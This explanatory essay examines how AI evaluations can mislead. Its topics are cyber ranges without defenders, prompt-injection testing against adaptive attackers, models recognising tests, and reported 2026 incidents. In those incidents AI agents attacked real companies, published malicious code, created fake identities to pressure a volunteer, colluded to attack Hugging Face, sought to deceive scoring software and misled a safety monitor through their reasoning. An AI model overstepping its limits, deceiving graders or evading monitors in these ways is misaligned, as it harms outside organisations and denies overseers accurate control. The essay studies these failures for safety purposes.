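Chance alone could explain the rise from three to six. But the later version of Mythos Preview also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before, so some of the improvement is probably real. The number of steps is a finer measure. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached 28.5.

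AISI acknowledged that the range was easy because it had no active defenders or defensive software and did not penalize agents for actions that would trigger alerts. CAISI adds that the designers deliberately left a route through the network, so every attacker faced a solvable problem. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

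Defenders could make a large difference because the attack is long. If each of the 32 steps carried a 5% chance that somebody would notice and stop the attack, the chance of getting through all of them without being stopped would be 0.95³², or about 19%. An agent that now finishes 30% of its attempts would then finish about 6%. The real drop might be smaller, since an agent that expected defenders could move more carefully.

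Real companies also don't respond to every alert. Prinos and Brush (2026), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, cite a four-year study in which security analysts received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which only 0.01% came from true attacks. That is about 2 to 13 real alerts a day, which are easy to miss among the others. A range in which somebody acted on every alert would therefore make attackers look weaker than they are.

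### What happens when something fights back

Prinos and Brush work for Horizon3.ai, a security company that sells an automated attacker for testing networks. They ran it against eight computers protected by Microsoft's commercial defence software. In early trials, the software locked accounts, isolated machines and stopped the attack so quickly that several runs in a row produced almost no data. Alerts left over from previous runs had made the software more sensitive to signs of attack. They began clearing these alerts between runs, which made the runs comparable but also removed the alert history that the software would have in a real company.

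In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues tested an attacking agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 on the same networks with and without a defending AI agent. The defender could change passwords, block traffic and shut down suspicious programs. On two simpler networks, they counted how many hidden flags the attacker captured in an hour. On two professional training ranges, they counted how many computers the attacker took over. On those ranges, the defender had a 30-minute head start, a full description of the network and the administrators' passwords.

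| Network | Defender | Attacker's result, undefended → defended |
|---|---|---|
| 6 computers | An agent on one computer | 6 of 6 flags → 4 |
| 6 computers | An agent on each computer, or one agent in charge of all | 6 of 6 flags → 0 |
| 30 computers | An agent on one computer | 20 of 30 flags → 18 to 21 |
| 30 computers | An agent on each computer, or one agent in charge of all | 20 of 30 flags → 0 |
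| Company | Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 of 13 computers → 6 |
| Company | alias2-mini, a smaller model | 11 of 13 computers → 11 |
| Military | Either model | 16 computers → 0 |

According to the paper's summary, defenders reduced attackers' success to between 0 and 55%. The 55% seems to be the six computers lost on the defended company network divided by the 11 lost without a defender. That range leaves out the worst cases in the table. The attacker still captured 60 to 70% of the flags against a defender on a single computer, and the smaller model gave the company network no measurable protection.

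Some of the defences with perfect scores would also be unacceptable in real use. On the 30-computer network, the successful defenders blocked traffic so thoroughly that nobody could reach any server. At a real company, this would have shut out customers and staff along with the attacker. The score counted only captured flags, so a defender who unplugged the whole network would have received full marks.

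The 16 to 0 result on the military network is weaker evidence than it looks. Without a defender, the attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take the network, and in one session of just over four hours it captured only three computers. The researchers ended one defended run after less than seven hours and the other after less than five, when the attacker had stopped making progress. In the shorter run, the defender, which was the smaller model, had put its blocking rules on its own machine and was watching the wrong part of the network. Strong passwords and other existing protections stopped the attacker, so the run is weak evidence about that defender's value.

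Luck could also explain part of the difference on the company network. In an earlier undefended session, in which some workstations crashed, the attacker took over six computers, as many as it later took from the Claude defender. The defended attack did last three times as long as the best undefended one, but each defender was run only once, so it is hard to know how typical that was.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that their results probably overestimate how well defenders detect attacks. They told the attacker to be stealthy, but it still set off thousands of alerts. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which developed the smaller defending model, and others work for the company that supplied the professional ranges.

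*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, covered 20 runs on the two professional ranges. The researchers instructed the attacker to imitate five state-backed hacking groups and used two defending models. In all ten runs on the company network, the attackers compromised between two and 12 computers. On the military network, all ten runs ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. The choice of network therefore mattered more than which group the attacker imitated or which model defended. An evaluator who used only one range would have reported either that AI attackers always beat AI defenders or that they never do.

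### Harder ranges from official testers

AISI said in April that it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks, and its next major test included some of this. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated research company with stronger security controls and no planted attack route. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of its target in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its attempts that ran to the end. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

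Twelve successes in 12 attempts support a true rate of at least about 78%, by the calculation at the start, so the small number of attempts is much less of a problem here than on The Last Ones. The two Astra models also found routes that the designers had not put in the range, which answers one objection to the earlier range. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that they did this by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, something AISI had not seen on its previous ranges.

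GPT-6.2 Astra's typical attack took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the time of the model's fastest run. Some newspapers contrasted those five hours with the five months people had spent on the range, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that people spent those months building the test, so the two times aren't comparable.

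Zero Energy ran automated protection on its computers but still had no person or AI agent to investigate and respond to what that software detected. The testers had also turned off one Windows security feature because it worked badly inside the simulation. A mistake in the network's settings let the models reach protected systems earlier than AISI intended. AISI plans to run separate tests from outside the network and from a foothold inside it, which would show how much this mistake helped the models.

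Other evidence suggests that avoiding detection is harder for these models than moving through a network. The security company Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks but 52% on tasks that required evasion. The Last Ones did not measure evasion, and Zero Energy measured it only against automated software.

### Prompt injection and attackers who go second

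An AI agent can also be the target. To book a trip or sort an inbox, it has to read web pages and messages written by strangers, which the model receives alongside the user's instructions. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides text there to redirect the agent, for example to make it forward private files.

Developers commonly test for prompt injection with a fixed set of attacks. They place each one in material that the agent will read and measure how often the agent obeys, which is called the attack success rate. A low rate is supposed to mean that the agent is safe. But the attacks stay the same when the developer adds a defence, so the developer can adjust the defence until the attacks on the list stop working. An attacker can then study the finished defence and look for an attack that isn't on the list.

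In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Some of the defences were against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users try to talk a model out of its restrictions. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although most of these defences were originally published with reported attack success rates close to zero.

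More attacks of the same kind would not have revealed the problem. If an agent resists 1,000 attacks from a list, the rule of three puts its failure rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence. That bound applies only to attacks like those on the list, and an attacker who can write new ones may use other kinds.

Repeated attempts increase the risk further. If each new attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who tries 300 times has a 95% chance. Almost any patient attacker could therefore take over an agent with a reported attack success rate of 1%. An attacker who learns from failed attempts would need fewer tries.

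Defenders of fixed tests can reply that the attackers in the 2025 study had unusual advantages, because they knew how each defence worked and could devote large resources to getting round it. Somebody who hides text on a web page may never find out whether an agent obeyed it. The 90% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many malicious web pages would succeed on an ordinary day, though it is a better guide to what happens when a capable attacker targets an agent.

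That attacker may be able to buy access to the same agent, try out attacks in private, and use one on the victim only when it works. Because many customers use the same agent, an attack that works on one may work on the others until the developer fixes the flaw, much as Russian jamming affected Excalibur shells in general.

A fixed set of attacks is still useful for checking that an old weakness has not returned. In 2026, OpenAI tested the jailbreak protections of GPT-6 Astra by repeating jailbreaks from previous rounds of testing and then running new attacks with its latest automated attackers. This is better than relying on the old list alone, although automated attackers built by the developer may miss the same weaknesses the developer does.

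A low success rate for adaptive attackers also depends on how hard they tried. The rate is more informative if the developer states how many attempts the attackers made, how much they knew about the defence and whether they were still improving when the test stopped.

### Which way the error points

Both kinds of test omit an opponent who responds, but the resulting errors have opposite effects on a decision about safety.

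| Test | Who is missing | What the score overstates | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on an undefended network | A defender who notices and reacts | How much damage the agent could do | Too much caution |
| Fixed set of prompt injections | An attacker who learns | How safe the agent is to use | Too little caution |

A government that restricts a model for breaking into an undefended network may be restricting one that real security teams could have stopped. A company might also give an agent access to its email because the agent resisted a list of old attacks, and then have that email stolen by the first person who writes a new attack. The second mistake is usually worse, and the company may not discover it until after the damage is done.

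Too much caution, such as strict limits on these models, would make defenders' work harder, because they can use the same abilities. AISI had several models search a test version of its own research platform for faulty settings, and its staff found and fixed several real problems.

An undefended range can also understate what an agent can do. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the paper on AISI's first two ranges, found that agents kept improving as testers let them process more text, with gains of up to 59%. Real attackers may spend more than a tester does, add better software or guide the agent themselves. For these reasons AISI calls its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Thesis9. Nobody has measured whether the limited budget lowers scores more than the missing security team raises them.

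Supporting software can change results a great deal. The consultancy Booz Allen tested models against a defended network without such software, because it wanted to measure what each model could do alone. Only Claude Mythos reached the end. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that the ranking did not hold once the models had supporting software. A ranking of unaided models is of limited use to someone who expects attackers to use whatever tools they can get.

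Adding a defender to a range does not remove the error and may reverse it. If the attacker is easy to detect, or the defender can cut off every user without penalty, the range makes the network look safer than it is. An official who relaxed because an AI defender had kept an attacker out of all 15 computers would be making a more dangerous mistake than one who overestimated the threat.

Whether an overstated attack score leads to too much caution or too little also depends on who uses it. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to look for weaknesses in its network, and the agent's maker advertises its success on an undefended range. If the agent finds nothing, the company may conclude too readily that its network is secure.

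As with other easy tests, a failure is more informative than a success, because an agent that obeys an attack from an old, public list is not ready to read email from strangers.

Judging a model that the public can use often requires both kinds of test. AISI switched off the Astra models' safeguards for its Zero Energy runs, so the results do not describe the versions that OpenAI offers to ordinary customers. Those versions should refuse to carry out such an attack, but whether they refuse a determined user depends on how well their safeguards resist jailbreaks. Testing with a fixed list of old jailbreaks would make the safeguards look stronger than they are.

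## AI agents that misjudged whether they were being tested

Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars, close to half a million of them in the United States, with software that recognised an emissions test. In the official test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a fixed schedule of speeds, and nobody turns the steering wheel. The US Environmental Protection Agency explained in September 2015 that the software checked the steering wheel's position, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. If these matched the official test, the car ran its pollution controls in full. On the road it cut them back and emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

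In 2014, engineers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and measured their emissions on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagens that had passed in the laboratory emitted 5 to 35 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so the instruments and roads did not explain the Volkswagens' results. Repeating the laboratory test would not have revealed the excess emissions, because Volkswagen's software detected the test by its fixed schedule.

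An AI agent may also treat a test differently from real work, although nobody has programmed it to. AISI calls this evaluation awareness, when a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour as a result. Let t be the share of runs in which an agent assumes that it is in a test. Then:

harm rate = t × (harm rate when it assumes a test) + (1 − t) × (harm rate when it does not)

Volkswagen's software almost always recognized a laboratory test and almost never mistook road driving for one, so the official test measured only the harm rate when the software judged that it was being tested. Two hypothetical agents show that a test can either understate or overstate the harm a system does in real use. Both correctly identify 90% of tests and mistake 10% of real jobs for tests.

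| Invented agent | Harm when it assumes a test | Harm when it does not | Harm rate in tests | Harm rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful when tested | 1% | 10% | 1.9% | 9.1% |
| Careless when tested | 10% | 1% | 9.1% | 1.9% |

The first agent matches the Volkswagen case. The second looks worse in tests than it is in use, but only while it can tell tests from real jobs. If it mistook 90% of real jobs for tests, its harm rate in use would also be 9.1%.

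### How an agent can recognise a test

In AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, researchers put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and asked it to find out where it was and why. The agent identified AISI by name, worked out an employee's full name from a username, and reconstructed a timeline of the institute's research. When the researchers hid these clues, it found others. Removing everything may not help either, because an empty computer is also a sign of a test. The experiment measured what an agent can discover when asked to investigate, which is more than it would usually look for.

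Developers publish system cards about their new models' abilities and safety, and use them to report how often a model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic published one for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests. The share was higher in scenarios about resisting shutdown or working with little supervision. Good behaviour in those scenarios matters most for safety, but the model's more frequent suspicion of a test makes their scores less reliable than the others.

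A model's suspicion that it is being tested does not prove that it would have acted differently otherwise. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes this difficulty with the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was much better than its predecessors at noticing tests. Anthropic's researchers concluded that its good behaviour under observation was not malicious, but they found it harder to tell how well it would behave unobserved.

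Testers can try to make a test look like real work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a simulation in which models work as coding agents inside an AI company. None of the models tested could reliably distinguish records of the simulated work from records of real use. This is good evidence about those models in that job, but it does not cover later models or other kinds of work.

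### The intrusions during Anthropic's tests

In 2026 several AI agents mistook the real internet for a simulation, the opposite of the mistake testers usually worry about. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment, and Anthropic began searching its own records two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents involving six runs.

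The search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found a fourth incident among them in August while gathering records for METR, bringing the total to four incidents in seven runs. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including many from outside cybersecurity, and found nothing else as serious.

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag challenges built by the security company Irregular. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies left the connection open. Claude's instructions also set no limits on where it could look for the flag. The agents did not have to break out of anything to reach the internet, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction on this point.

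| Model | How it responded to signs that the target was real | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Almost never considered that it might be attacking an outsider | It entered an outside organisation's systems and stopped when its budget ran out |
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | Recognised a real company but assumed that it was part of the exercise | It took data from the company and did not stop in any run because the company was real |
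| Claude Mythos 5 | Suspected that it was on the real internet, then talked itself out of it | It published harmful software that 15 outside systems ran, and entered one company's database |
| Internal research model | Tested whether the internet was real and decided that it was a replica | It entered one company's systems, later recognised the company as real and stopped |

By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusions. Anthropic believes the 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new software to check it.

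The rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, averages over many runs in which the agent had a working target and no reason to look elsewhere. In three of the four incidents, the agent had lost its target or failed to get what it needed from it. The early Opus 4.6 had accidentally broken its target. It tried eight times to give up, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented it from ending the task.

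### From a reasonable mistake to biased reasoning

In July, Anthropic put most of the blame on the test set-up and said the models had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, still blamed poor security but also identified two faults in the models. On 9 September, Anthropic described these faults as biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when that could do harm. Anthropic also said it should not have relied only on Claude's statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

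A good argument supports the July view. Suppose an agent starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation, because the developer has said so and most of its training took place in simulations. A clue that is ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation should lower its confidence to about 91%. If the clues are independent, a second should lower it to about 50% and a third to 9%. But a designer who builds a convincing copy of the internet fakes all the clues together, so dozens of them may provide little more evidence than one.

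Anthropic tested this by showing separate copies of Mythos 5 the results it had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly described them that way in about 1% of cases. This comparison alone does not prove bias, because the copies lacked the earlier context, including the false statement about internet access.

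The replays are stronger evidence. Anthropic restarted the run just before important decisions, changed what Mythos 5 saw, and recorded what it did next:

| What Anthropic added | Result |
|---|---|
| Evidence that the internet was real | Replays in which Mythos 5 said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went outside the test environment in about 45%, much as before |
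| A plain statement that the host was on the public internet | It never published the harmful software by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so |
| A reminder to stay within the named systems | It stopped at once in 90% of replays |
| The same reminder, three steps earlier | It stopped in 40% of replays |

Mythos 5 went ahead no less often when it said that the target might be real, so its mistaken belief was not the whole cause. Even a reasonable belief in a simulation would therefore not excuse the behaviour. Its own estimates do not justify it either. When asked during one replay, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered the figure to 1 or 2% when asked why it was continuing. At 5%, an agent that took the same risk 20 times would attack a real organisation about once, and all it could gain was a point in a test.

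Anthropic also compared Mythos 5's words with readings of its internal activity. The readings contained hints of doubts that the model had not expressed, but the tools used to make them can produce false explanations, and Anthropic treats the results as weak evidence.

Opus 4.7 had a different fault, which was that it hardly ever checked whether it had permission. It had already identified the company as real, so adding proof that the business was years old made little difference. It acted against the company in about 69% of unaltered replays and 67% of replays with that proof. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and a firm instruction from the user reduced it to zero. A test that measured only whether Opus 4.7 could tell a simulation from reality would have missed this fault.

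When Anthropic replayed the moment at which the research model had decided to stop, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. That decision had been the most encouraging part of the July account, and Anthropic had cautiously suggested that newer models might respond better. If each further set of ten actions carried the same independent chance, the model would have needed about 120 actions to have an even chance of stopping, but it might never have stopped if its decisions were closely linked.

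Biased reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic searched the record of the Mythos 5 incident with the software it uses to detect reckless behaviour, which flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning, the software flagged about half. It had missed most of these actions because the reasoning explained that everything was simulated.

### The UK incident and the attack on Hugging Face

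AISI had a similar incident in late July, but had deliberately given agents internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models on two cyber ranges. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
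| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add harmful code to a public software project and created false identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting it. The volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it said several cases came close to causing it.

Nine runs in 43 is 21%, thousands of times higher than the rate in Anthropic's first review. The rate was higher largely because AISI's task was hard and mistakes in some of the instructions led the agent to think that no permitted solution existed. But in some runs Mythos 5 misbehaved even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly. The 43 runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so the 21% is an uncertain estimate even for the same model on the same task.

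AISI and Anthropic each investigated the model's behaviour as well as the security failure, and Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) alongside AISI's study. AISI (2026) describes alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for deciding that the people it targeted were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers, though Mythos 5 stood out. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model says that nothing is real.

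Confusion about what was real does not excuse what the OpenAI agents did. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although they realised this was unethical and outside their task. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) notes that earlier accounts had involved only one or two agents.

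These agents misjudged how OpenAI would score them. Many had impossible tasks and already knew how to produce the right answer dishonestly. But they wrongly believed that the scoring software would read their records to check how they had got the answer. This belief did not make them behave better, and they looked for ways to deceive the software.

METR agreed in September to investigate Anthropic's four incidents independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to staff and records. It appears not to have published its findings by early December. METR also did a lighter review of Anthropic's wider claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the claim as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited.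 They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication but removed nothing.

### Whether newer models have improved

Anthropic simulated the conditions of the incidents and tested its other models in them. In one test, the only solution to a hacking challenge lay outside the permitted systems, and Anthropic counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. In another, agents had ordinary computing jobs that they could not finish without going outside their sandbox.

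| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking test | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The newest models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did much better than Mythos 5 in the hacking test, but no better than Opus 4.6 and 4.7. This is stronger evidence that Mythos 5 was unusually bad than that models are steadily improving. The sandbox test gives better evidence of a trend. It also suggests that the problem extends beyond hacking exercises, although Anthropic considers behaviour as severe as in the incidents unlikely in ordinary use and says its usual safeguards would have blocked it.

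The percentages are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because the software that ran the hacking test tried to provoke misconduct. A harder problem is that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only in runs in which they said, correctly, that the environment was fake. The test therefore can't show whether their rates would fall to nearly zero on the real internet because they recognised it, or stay near 30% because they mistook it for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did.

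According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they notice the test. Anthropic has some direct evidence for training. It gave one copy of a half-trained Mythos 5 more practice at respecting limits, including impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. On a scale from 1 to 10 (most biased), that copy averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. But Anthropic measured both in simulations, so the extra training might also have taught the model how to behave in a test.

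Before the release, Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of this practice and one without. The version without it did slightly worse in alignment tests. The gap was within the usual variation between runs, but the tests were too imprecise to rule out a difference that mattered. Anthropic released that version, which employees found more pleasant to use, and now calls leaving out the practice a mistake.

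Anthropic also admits that its tests before release "did not anticipate" the incidents. The tests had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. The score therefore gave no weight to that combination, just as the Army's Patriot tests gave none to long running times. Anthropic has since added such an exercise, but a new scenario mostly protects against a repeat of the incident that prompted it.

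### Tests built from recorded use

A developer can test a model on real conversations instead of inventing realistic scenarios. In a method OpenAI described in December 2025, its researchers took conversations between users and an older model, removed identifying details, deleted the last answer, and had a new model write a replacement. They then checked the new answers for misconduct. The requests contain few signs of a test because real users wrote them.

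OpenAI reported that the method revealed an odd deception by GPT-5.1, which used its web browser as a calculator and presented the result as if it had searched the web. This behaviour made up much of the deception OpenAI measured once people were using the model. The method therefore predicted a common fault that shows in a single answer, but this is little evidence that it can predict rare faults that develop over hundreds of steps.

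Agents are harder to test this way because a recording contains only the results of the old agent's actions. If the new agent opens a different file or tries a different website, somebody has to invent the response. Waymo's simulations of safety drivers' takeovers had the same problem. Each invented response also gives the agent another chance to notice something false.

Anthropic's replays avoid most of this by asking only for the next step. It restarted three of the incidents at the point where the original model was about to do harm, and counted how often a model held back:

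| Incident | Original model | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 23% | 100% | About 85% |
| Internal research model | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | About 75% |
| Opus 4.7 | 17% | About 48% | About 82% |

A developer who had replayed only the first incident would have concluded that Opus 5 was completely safe, but in replays of the second it carried on almost every time. Each replay also starts with a long record of another model's actions. Opus 5 might never have reached that point by itself, or might have reached a worse one. Because agents tend to continue what they are already doing, as the fading effect of the scope reminder showed, Opus 5's behavior in a replay may partly result from the other model's earlier actions.

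Recordings of past use also reflect what people asked of earlier models. Users give a more capable agent longer tasks and more access, so old recordings don't show how it will behave under those conditions.

Rare events are easy to miss even in a large sample. If Anthropic had randomly sampled 10,000 of its 141,006 runs, it would have had only a 36% chance of including any of the six it found in July. It found them by searching all the runs, after the agents had entered the companies' systems.
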